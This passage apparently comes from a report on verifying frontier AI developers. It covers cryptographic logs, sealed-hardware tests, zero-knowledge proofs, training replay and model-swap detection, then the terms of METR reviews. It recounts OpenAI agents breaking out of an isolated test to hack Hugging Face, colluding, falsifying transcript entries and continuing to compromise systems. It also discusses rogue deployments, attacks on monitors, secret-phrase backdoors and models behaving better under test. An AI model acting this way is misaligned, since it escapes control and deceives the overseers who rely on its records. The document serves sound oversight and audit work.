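But companies often convert a model to a less precise number format to make it cheaper to run, which completely changes its hash. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the conversion inside sealed hardware, which then signs a statement linking the two hashes. The same weights can also behave differently with weaker filters, new tools or another system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before each conversation), so the developer should hash those settings too. A published hash doesn't prove that the company's live service uses that file.

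To protect a log, a developer can hash every entry, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single hash is left. This is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root. Anyone who holds the root can detect a change to any entry. The developer can also prove that one entry belongs to the log without showing the others, by supplying the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. For a log of 40 million entries, this takes 26 hashes, less than a kilobyte. If an entry is easy to guess, such as "monitor off", the developer should add a random number before hashing it, or outsiders could find it by trying the likely possibilities.

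In *SciCheck* (2026), the researcher hashes the saved checkpoints into a tree at the end of each pass through the training data and puts the tree's root on a ledger that the researcher can't rewrite. An auditor could simply ask the developer for the root of every important log once an hour, because a developer that has the only copy of a root can rewrite it together with the log.

These methods protect an entry only after somebody hashes it. A false entry still gets a valid hash, as Wirecard's forged bank statements would have. A log of 40 million requests can be intact and still lack another million that never reached the monitor. It therefore helps if the computers that run the model hash the entries, instead of the team whose work the auditor is checking.

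### Tests in sealed hardware

Developers don't want to hand over a model's weights, and auditors don't want developers to see the test questions. Sealed hardware, called a trusted execution environment, lets both sides put their secrets into one machine without either being able to read the other's. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that such a machine encrypts its memory with keys that its operator never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software it loaded. This signed measurement is called hardware attestation, and it differs from the attestations that OpenAI may give Apollo, which are statements by the company.

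In the procedure that Schnabl and colleagues built, a test runs as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The sealed machine starts, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement about its software and the key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the hardware vendor's public key. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only this machine can read them.
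4. The machine runs the test and releases one overall result.
5. It signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and this goes into a public log.

A customer who later uses the model in sealed hardware can check that its hash is the one in the log.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and was very slow. It produced 1.84 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside sealed hardware, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. The researchers had to compress the small model they used, Llama 3.1 8B, to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, and the uncompressed version scored 58.9%.

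Newer chips have removed most of this penalty. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% when running large models on Nvidia's B200 chips in sealed mode and 10% to 13% when training them, although badly configured software caused slowdowns of 30% to 40%. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of technology, and tested a single server with eight chips. Checking the signatures took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026).

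Security, which Asad and Grunseid took for granted, is now a bigger worry than cost. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. A bug in the test can therefore produce a wrong score with a valid signature. The guarantees also exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and researchers have already demonstrated practical ones, such as tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this weakness to designers' choice to accept less resistance to physical attack in return for speed.

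Companies that use sealed hardware usually rent it from a cloud provider and trust the provider not to open it. In an audit, the developer has a motive to cheat and may own the building that houses the test machine. The auditor should therefore insist that the machine be kept in a room that neither side can enter alone.

Everyone also has to trust the chip maker that signs the attestation. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, so it would be vouching for audits under an agreement that covers its own models. Google mostly uses its own chips, and with attestations from those chips it would be vouching for itself.

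### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets its reader check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the secret numbers in it. With one, a customer could check that an answer came from the published model without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker.

The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights in a form that allows proofs about them. It then rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations in whole numbers. For each answer it wants to prove, it computes every intermediate value and produces a proof that these values satisfy the equations. A checker tests the proof against random challenges, which a false proof would almost certainly fail. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing the proof takes several orders of magnitude longer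 than the original calculation. One reason is that AI chips are built for quick, imprecise arithmetic, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers.

Proving times have dropped quickly. zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In November 2026, *Sable* (2026) reported 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the zkLLM example would take 13 to 20 seconds. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip, and Sable's proofs do not yet hide the weights. Another system, FlashProve, does hide them, with a similar proving time per parameter.

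If proving time grew in proportion to the size of the computation, a 1,000-token answer from a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token would take 8 to 13 minutes to prove. A developer could prove a few hundred answers that an auditor picks, but not all its traffic.

A faster kind of proof gives a weaker guarantee. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the activations behind an answer, then reveals those along a path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and revealing one value took a tiny fraction of that, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the calculation. But the guarantee rests on an experimental finding that different models produce clearly different activations, whereas zkLLM's rests on cryptography. Each proof also reveals a few of the weights.

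Nobody can yet prove a large training run in this way. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself, even when the training changes only a small add-on to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that a finished model achieves a claimed training score on text the auditor picks. The proof took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text, after a one-off preparation of a little over two minutes per billion parameters. The time needed doesn't depend on how long the training was, but auditors can't learn from the proof what else was in the training data.

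An auditor who already works inside the company has little use for these proofs, because re-running the model takes far less computing. They are better suited to people whom the developer will never let in, such as customers or a foreign government. Like sealed hardware, the proofs can only cover calculations that the developer has disclosed.

### Re-running part of a training run

Auditors can check whether a developer trained a model the way it claims, for example without data on making pathogens, by repeating parts of the training. In the procedure *SciCheck* describes, the developer cuts the run into segments and, for each one, saves the weights and other settings at the start, the list of training examples used, and the weights at the end. It combines hashes of all this in a hash tree and publishes the root. A random number generated only after publication, such as the hash of the next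 block on a public blockchain, determines which segments the auditor will check. The auditor restores the starting point of each chosen segment, repeats the steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the saved ones. *OVIG* (2026) relies on a similar replay by a committee on its own machines.

The developer should commit to its evidence before it learns which segments the auditor will check, because otherwise it could be honest in those segments and cheat in the rest. Jin and colleagues add that checking before training ends may reveal a pattern in the auditor's choices, so it is safer to wait until the developer has committed to everything.

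In tests with blocks that cover a few layers of the model for a few steps, keeping the records made fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model take 11% to 28% longer. The records for every 2,048 training examples filled 179 to 304 gigabytes. Checking one block in sealed hardware took between half a minute and two minutes.

If somebody has tampered with *k* blocks and the auditor checks a random fraction π of all blocks, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

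1 − (1 − π)^*k*

If an auditor checks a random 1% of 1,000 blocks and 100 of them are bad, the chance of catching at least one is about 65%. If only one is bad, the chance is 1%, so a clever cheat will tamper with as few blocks as possible. An auditor mainly worried about poisoned data can do better by checking, at every step, only the block where the data enters the model.

Repeating part of a frontier model's training run is expensive, but not unreasonably so. In the earlier example of a run that took 43.2 million chip-hours, repeating 1% would take 432,000 chip-hours, or about $860,000 at $2 each. Finding enough chips is harder, because the work would occupy 20,000 of them for almost a day and the only suitable cluster may belong to the developer.

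An auditor who repeats a training run never gets exactly the same result, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and a careful developer can keep the effects of cheating small enough to be accepted. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared run took place, and the developer could still have trained another model elsewhere.

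### Meters on the chips

Auditors looking for undeclared runs have to estimate how busy the chips were. A trustworthy meter on every chip would let them measure it instead.

Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, memory traffic and power use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). However, an auditor would normally get these numbers through software that the developer controls, so the developer could alter them. A stronger design adds a separate security processor, inside a tamper-resistant casing, that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. The developer could then release detailed logs of a training run or, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests, only a signed statement that these chips had followed a given rule up to a given date.

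*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what such a device needs, including an accurate clock, a view of the chip's actual work, and protection against false statements signed with a stolen key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that developers of the technology could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. But in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the technology as immature, with no working prototypes. So auditors hired under the Accord can't use these meters, and nobody knows what they would cost. A meter can't count the work of chips that lack one, and a count of operations doesn't show what they were for.

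Auditors might get a simpler device sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest data diodes, which let a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre and nothing in. That information could show, for example, that the machines are still running a model the auditors have examined and not training a new one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes adding checks outside the chips, such as network taps and physical sensors, so that a developer would have to fool several unrelated instruments at once.

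### One protocol, worked through

Some of these checks work better together. For example, an auditor might want to confirm that customers get the version of a model that passed the safety tests.

1. The developer publishes the hash of the model's weights and settings.
2. The auditor tests that model in sealed hardware. The attestation includes the hash, so the developer can't substitute a better-behaved model for the test.
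3. Over the following months, the auditor sends requests to the live service from ordinary customer accounts. With each answer, the service returns a hash of the internal scores that led to its choice of words.
4. After receiving an answer, the auditor reveals who they are. The developer must re-run the request in sealed hardware, on the model with the published hash, and the auditor compares the two.

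Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, tested a very similar way of sampling and re-running live answers.

The comparison is hard because an honest re-run often gives a different text. Small rounding differences can change one token (a word or part of a word), which then changes everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same request, sent 1,000 times to a model that always picked its top-scoring token, produced 80 different answers. In the paper's method, the re-run follows the live answer token by token, with the same random numbers, and is checked for which token it would have picked at each point. More than 98% of the tokens then match. From 300 tokens of text, the method could almost always detect a model compressed to a 4-bit format.

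Guo and colleagues instead compare the scores behind each word, and flag an answer if too many of the scores are far apart. They flagged 42% to 99% of answers when a smaller model had secretly replaced the real one, and 1.3% to 10.3% when the provider ran the real model in a less precise number format. They estimate that their test would wrongly flag fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers, but they extrapolated this from a few thousand.

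The chance of catching a swap follows from these figures. If the developer swaps the model in a share *f* of its answers, a re-run exposes a swapped answer with probability *d*, and the auditor checks *n* answers, then

chance of at least one detection = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^*n*

If the developer has swapped the model in every answer and *d* is 42%, the lowest figure for a smaller model, checking ten answers gives a 99.6% chance of catching the swap. The table shows how many answers the auditor has to check for a 95% chance, using the lowest detection rates from the experiment.

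| Share of answers affected | A smaller model (*d* = 42%) | The same model in a cheaper format (*d* = 1.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 229 |
| 10% | 70 | 2,303 |
| 1% | 712 | about 23,000 |
| 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 230,000 |

The bottom right figure is unrealistic. Cheating on that scale would produce 1.3 correct flags per 100,000 answers, and honest answers might produce almost one false flag per 100,000, so the auditor could hardly tell a cheating provider from an honest one. Even with 7,100 checks there could be a 7% chance of at least one false flag, which is too high for a public accusation. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest checking 3,000 answers a day and raising the alarm only at four flags. An honest provider would then face a false alarm on fewer than one day in ten million. If a provider cheated on 10% of its answers, and each of those had a 1% chance of being flagged when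 checked, it would have at least a 30% chance of being caught on any given day and would almost certainly be caught within a month.

This is practical. Recording the scores slowed the service by 1% or less. Re-running an answer in a sealed ordinary processor took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but a large provider would re-run only a few thousand of perhaps billions of answers a day.

However, the protocol assumes that the developer can't recognise the auditor's accounts. If it can, it could serve them the right model every time, and sending more requests wouldn't help. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could cheat in a similar way by behaving well only on the settings that testers use. The auditor could reduce this risk by re-running past requests from real customers, if the customers agree.

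Small changes to a model are also harder to spot than a complete replacement. Someone could fine-tune the tested model to misbehave only when a request contains a secret phrase. Its answers to ordinary requests might be close enough to the original's to pass, so the 42% figure wouldn't apply. The protocol doesn't help either if the tested model is the live one but behaves better when it recognises a test.

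For safety, the protocol's largest gap is that it covers only the service customers use. A developer may run a more capable model in-house and never publish a hash for it. Guo and colleagues were concerned instead with companies that cheat customers to save money, and their assumptions reflect that.

If the developer won't cooperate, an auditor can still look for statistical differences between the live answers and those of a reference copy. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding that a third of the Llama services researchers checked deviated from the weights Meta published. But *CertClaim* (2026) points out that an honest provider that changes its system prompt or sampling settings can look as if it had swapped the model. Auditors could therefore use this method to decide where to ask questions, but shouldn't accuse anyone based on it alone.

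### What people can find out

Technical checks work best on things the auditor already knows about. An auditor will usually discover a model without a hash, or a cluster without a meter, only if someone mentions it or a record is inconsistent with other records.

Unannounced visits give a developer less time to falsify evidence. If an auditor asks on Monday for a list of last week's training jobs and gets it on Friday, the developer has had four days to alter it. If the auditor sits down next to an engineer and asks to see the list immediately, any forgery must already be in place. Embedded evaluators can do this on any working day, which is a good argument for embedding them. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections and short-notice interviews in AAL-4. Auditors have to know where to go, though, and a developer could rent computers from a provider they have never heard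 of.

Private interviews are a good way to find such omissions. An auditor will probably learn more by asking several people separately which models they used last month, and comparing their answers with the official list, than by asking "Does the monitor cover all internal use?", which invites the official answer. If two engineers mention a codename that isn't on the list, the auditor can look it up in the job records. But a company can keep a secret project within a small team that the auditor never meets.

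Whistleblowers can report what the auditor didn't think to ask about, and a report is more likely when more people know. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden training run has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 30 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. If only two people know that somebody disabled a safety feature, the chance is under 10%. Colleagues' decisions aren't really independent, because they share the same boss and the same fears, so 79% is probably too high. Reports will also become less likely as AI systems do more of the work and hidden projects need fewer people.

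Brundage and colleagues propose protected reporting channels and bounties for disclosing theft or unaccounted-for computing power. A bounty might help most with large hidden runs, because many people would each know a little about them. It would also attract false reports, so the auditor would have to check each one against the records. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, some of its staff may not come forward, however large the bounty.

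Auditors can compare sources that would have been hard to adjust to match. For example, an approval form may be dated 3 March when the test logs show that the last test finished on 5 March, or a safety report may mention four versions of a model when the job records show seven. The sources have to be independent. Two reports drawn from the same database count as one source, which is why the match between Wirecard's revenue and its trust accounts gave KPMG so little assurance. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to find out who produced each document and what incentives that person had. AI models may also distort the records they write or the analyses they carry out for auditors, so a model's summary of a log shouldn't count as a second source.

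Sometimes an auditor will know that evidence is missing but be unable to get it. If the company has no good reason for withholding it, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference and treat the refusal as evidence against the company's claim, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. For example, if the developer with the monitor refused without good reason to release its usage counts, the auditor could not report that the monitor covered all internal use just because nobody had found a gap.

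## Who sets the scope of a review and what gets published

A thorough audit can still mislead readers if the company chose the questions or cut the answers. METR completed two reviews in 2026 in which companies had power over the questions, the published answers, or both. It published the terms, including the limits it had accepted.

### Four companies and a silent exit

The Frontier Risk Report dealt with AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. The pilot went like this:

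1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning they write before answering. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
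4. METR wrote the public report. A week before publication it sent the companies a draft, for notice and not for approval, and then made minor corrections and additions.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them robust against serious security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Part of the evidence came from a separate exercise, in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts that exercise as the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer.

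None of the four companies could veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore read METR's private findings and then leave without the public learning that it had taken part. Readers cannot tell whether any company besides these four did so.

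Suppose ten companies joined a review that let them withdraw before publication, three had serious problems, and two of those three withdrew after reading their private reports. The public would see one troubled company in eight instead of three in ten. Financial audits have a safeguard against this. A US listed company that loses its auditor must announce it in a public filing within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with that auditor.

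The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that this judgment was subjective. It did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

METR says it accepted this because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, which affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not defend well and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what future assessors and the public should see. A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs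 the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Reviewers are right to leave out claims they can't defend, but leaving out comparisons between the companies is a greater loss to readers. A regulator or a large customer would want to know which of the four has the weakest safeguards. A company with poor monitoring gets the same verdict as the others, whereas a financial auditor gives each client its own opinion.

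### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to be isolated. On 29 July OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research agreed on an outside investigation, with seven questions, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
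- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to hide what they did?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to the bad behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had published the day before as a guide for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three topics from METR's guide were out of scope: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Those three would be the most useful for judging whether this could happen again. The question about the test is fair, but its answer is the most likely to reassure OpenAI, since a company can replace a bad test more easily than it can retrain a model.

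OpenAI also set the dates the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that related misbehaviour had begun during training in May, and that agents kept compromising its systems after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its systems then, but the investigators could not check this because it was out of scope. The scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

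OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as the outside reviewers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report covers the whole sequence of events, including the failure of its monitors to alert staff. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication or check its claims, though a reader who sees the two reports side by side could easily assume they had.

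The investigators were meant to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. For that visit and another on 5 and 6 August, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators described the gaps in this data, OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main channel for contacting one another. The two sets overlapped and together held about 1,300 different transcripts. If the work had ended on schedule, the report would have been based on about a fifth of these, selected by the company under investigation.

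With the larger set, the investigators could test whether their data was complete. They looked for the transcripts behind 100 random messages that agents had sent, and concluded that the agents in their data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, however, so the data captured only a little over 90% of the activity on the channel. Even tracing all 100 messages would have supported a figure of only about 97% with 95% confidence.

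About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from rerunning the model with different instructions to see what had caused the behaviour. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

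Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, paid for with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The model made errors that took a while to catch, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though the investigators saw only small and obvious cases.

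They call their answers preliminary and expect that some errors remain. They are less sure of their answers than they would be for a simpler incident, but they stand by their main claims. They also say that nobody could have done the work in the time available without AI.

Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report. OpenAI limited them to 30, so they paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also cut some details of the research model's training and use. After further comments from OpenAI, the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They acknowledge that the drafting was influenced by their worry that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in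 after the next incident.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong were divided over *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued against calling the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. That commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. Another complained mainly about the narrow range of dates and questions the report covered, and a third pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back for more data.

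The complaint about scope is the stronger one. The investigators could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they published plenty that embarrassed the company. But they had no findings on the questions they weren't allowed to investigate.

### What a redaction statement covers

METR opens both reports with a "redaction summary statement", in which it states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. When a company removes something important, the two sides try to agree on wording that describes the gap. If they can't, METR can qualify the statement so readers at least know that something important is missing.

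The Frontier Risk Report makes the statement without qualification, even though the companies had removed details that METR found interesting, so the statement doesn't mean that they removed little. METR alone decides what counts as important, and nobody else can check that decision without seeing the missing text.

A qualified redaction statement resembles a qualified opinion in accounting. However, a qualified opinion points to a problem with the accounts or the auditor's evidence, whereas METR qualifies a redaction statement if it has seen evidence that readers can't. A company could therefore get a damning report with a clean redaction statement, or a favourable report with a qualified one. Financial auditors don't need redaction statements because they keep nearly all of their evidence private, but official inspectors can open their files later. Nobody has that power over METR's files,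 so its readers depend much more on the evidence it can publish.

The accounting rules also cover limits on the auditor's access, which METR's statement leaves out. If a company won't let its auditor into one warehouse, and the stock there is material, the auditor has to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't query the main model or look beyond 13 July, yet the redaction statement at the top of their report is clean. They explain these limits in detail inside the report, but a reader who stops at the first page could miss them. A second statement at the top, listing the main access they lacked, would solve this.

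In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR judges redactions that Anthropic makes to its own text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) introduced four criteria:

- **Scope**: how much the company removed, and of what kind.
- **Justification**: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gives publicly.
- **Balancing test**: whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
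- **Materiality**: whether the missing text matters to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had made fairly small redactions, all marked in the text, about such things as how it filters training data. METR found them justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power it had used, but did not publish the number.

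METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) applied the same criteria to five redactions for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. METR could raise these minor objections only because it had read the redacted text.

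The criteria don't cover what a company leaves out of its report. Anthropic gave METR other information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether that information belonged in the report. Some of it persuaded METR to drop or soften criticisms, so readers have to take those changes on trust. The criteria also can't force a company to publish anything, as Anthropic showed when it heavily redacted METR's November report.

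### The letter and the October talks

Evaluators tried to settle these terms in advance. On 18 September 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed outsiders, they published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers have now signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. They ask for at least the following:

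1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Developers don't own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Developers admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board directly. Redaction has a time limit and serves only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
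4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues if their findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff, except to the data of customers and other third parties.

Many of the signatories work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from these terms. The conditions are still useful for judging METR's two reviews, neither of which meets all of them.

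| Condition | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Editorial control | METR wrote the text, using only the non-public facts that companies approved | The outsiders wrote the text, minus whatever OpenAI redacted |
| Limited grounds for redaction | No, companies could remove any non-public fact about themselves | No, OpenAI could remove any non-public fact except the general scope and terms |
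| Several organisations | METR | METR and Redwood |
| Open about terms | Yes, including the silent exit | Yes, including what was out of scope |
| Access like an employee's | Internal models and the information that companies chose to supply | Transcripts, other data on request and interviews, but not the main model |

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been asking for much more control than their public promises suggested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. According to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October because they feared for their trade secrets. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators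 seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, while it kept a right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

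Neither reply quite contradicts the story. Anthropic objected to a description of "all" its discussions, and OpenAI doesn't need to approve a full text if it can remove whatever it considers confidential. But in the following weeks, METR got better terms from Anthropic, and Apollo from OpenAI, than those Reuters described. These terms allow redactions but no veto over findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators can face pressure even without a veto. They know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", and the companies can decide whether it continues.

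The dispute was mostly about editing, but scope may matter more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assessment of the company would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) One remedy would be a minimum scope for every developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest that it cover how a developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. They want these areas assessed continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also propose that evaluators see anything else they request unless the company gives a specific reason to refuse. This would stop a company from leaving out its weakest area just by not mentioning it.

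### Why companies want the last word

Evaluators often don't know which facts would help a developer's rivals, but the developer does. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed part of one agent's name and some figures on the length of the transcripts, citing intellectual property. A rival's engineers might be able to use such details to estimate the scale of OpenAI's experiments, even though the redactions look excessive to an outsider. Publishing a fact by mistake is also harder to fix than redacting one by mistake, because a company can publish a redacted fact later but can't make a published one secret again.

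Some details, such as ways to evade a monitor, are dangerous as well as valuable. Companies also invite evaluators voluntarily, so a company that can't protect its secrets may stop inviting them. That possibility influenced how METR wrote about the Hugging Face incident.

These are good arguments for letting a company hold back particular facts, but not for letting it control a report's conclusions or emphasis, or whether the report appears at all. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors in many other industries see secrets and publish only their conclusions. There is little conflict over dangerous details, since the evaluators' own letter allows redactions for security and public safety. An evaluator who finds a hole in a monitor can usually wait to publish the details until the company has fixed it.

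Trade secrets are harder to handle, because the public can have good reason to know something that would also help a company's rivals. For example, rivals would like to know how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, and so would anyone worried that AI development is getting out of control. Any wording that gives the public this figure also gives it to rivals, so somebody has to decide whether disclosure or secrecy matters more. The company is a poor judge of this, especially when it hopes to go public soon. Evaluators aren't neutral either, because they get the credit for a striking report while the company bears most of the harm if a secret gets out.

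### A referee for disputed redactions

One compromise is to have an independent referee settle disputes over what gets published. The evaluator would send the company a draft, and the company would have perhaps ten working days to object to specific passages, giving a reason for each from an agreed list. The evaluator would publish everything else on schedule. For each passage still in dispute, both sides would propose a wording, and the referee, bound by the same confidentiality rules, would have to pick one of the two.

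Major League Baseball settles some salary disputes in this way, and the rule discourages extreme demands. Suppose an evaluator wants to publish that AI has made a company's research 2.3 times as fast, and the company wants to leave the number blank. If the company expects the referee to reject a blank, it does better by offering "between 1.5 and 3 times", which gives rivals less information than the exact figure but still gives the public roughly what it needs. Governments have something similar for their own secrets. In the US, a panel drawn from several agencies hears appeals about whether documents should stay classified.

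The workload would probably be small, given that Anthropic's March report had only five redactions. Finding a referee would be difficult because few people know enough about frontier AI to tell a real trade secret from an excuse, and many of the people with that knowledge work for a developer or own shares in one. The referee would also be one more person who could leak secrets. Developers would be reluctant to let an outsider make a binding decision about something as valuable as a model's architecture.

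Developers might accept a referee who can't order publication but says publicly whether each redaction was justified. METR already does this for the reports that Anthropic writes about itself, so Anthropic has accepted the principle. When METR writes the report and Anthropic redacts it, METR is a party to the dispute, and somebody else would have to judge the redactions.

The referee should read every redaction, including those that nobody disputes, because evaluators may not appeal often. METR set a high bar for contesting redactions in the Frontier Risk Report because it wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back would have the same reason not to appeal.

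Even then, a referee who ruled only on redactions would have changed little in the Hugging Face investigation, because the largest gaps came from the agreed dates and questions and from the model's deactivation. The agreement would have to let the referee rule on refused requests too. OpenAI might have persuaded a referee that the model was too dangerous to switch back on, but it would also have had to explain why the investigators should stop at 13 July, when OpenAI's agents were still breaking into the company's own systems.

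## Who appoints, pays and inspects the auditors

An evaluator that hopes a developer will invite it back has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer doesn't pay it. Auditors in most industries have a stronger reason, because the company they audit chooses them, pays them and can replace them next year.

One result is lenient findings. An auditor who discovers that a developer's monitor missed a million requests can call the gap material, or decide that the requests were probably harmless repeats and mention them in an appendix. Either choice may be defensible, so an auditor who wants to keep the client can pick the milder one without feeling dishonest.

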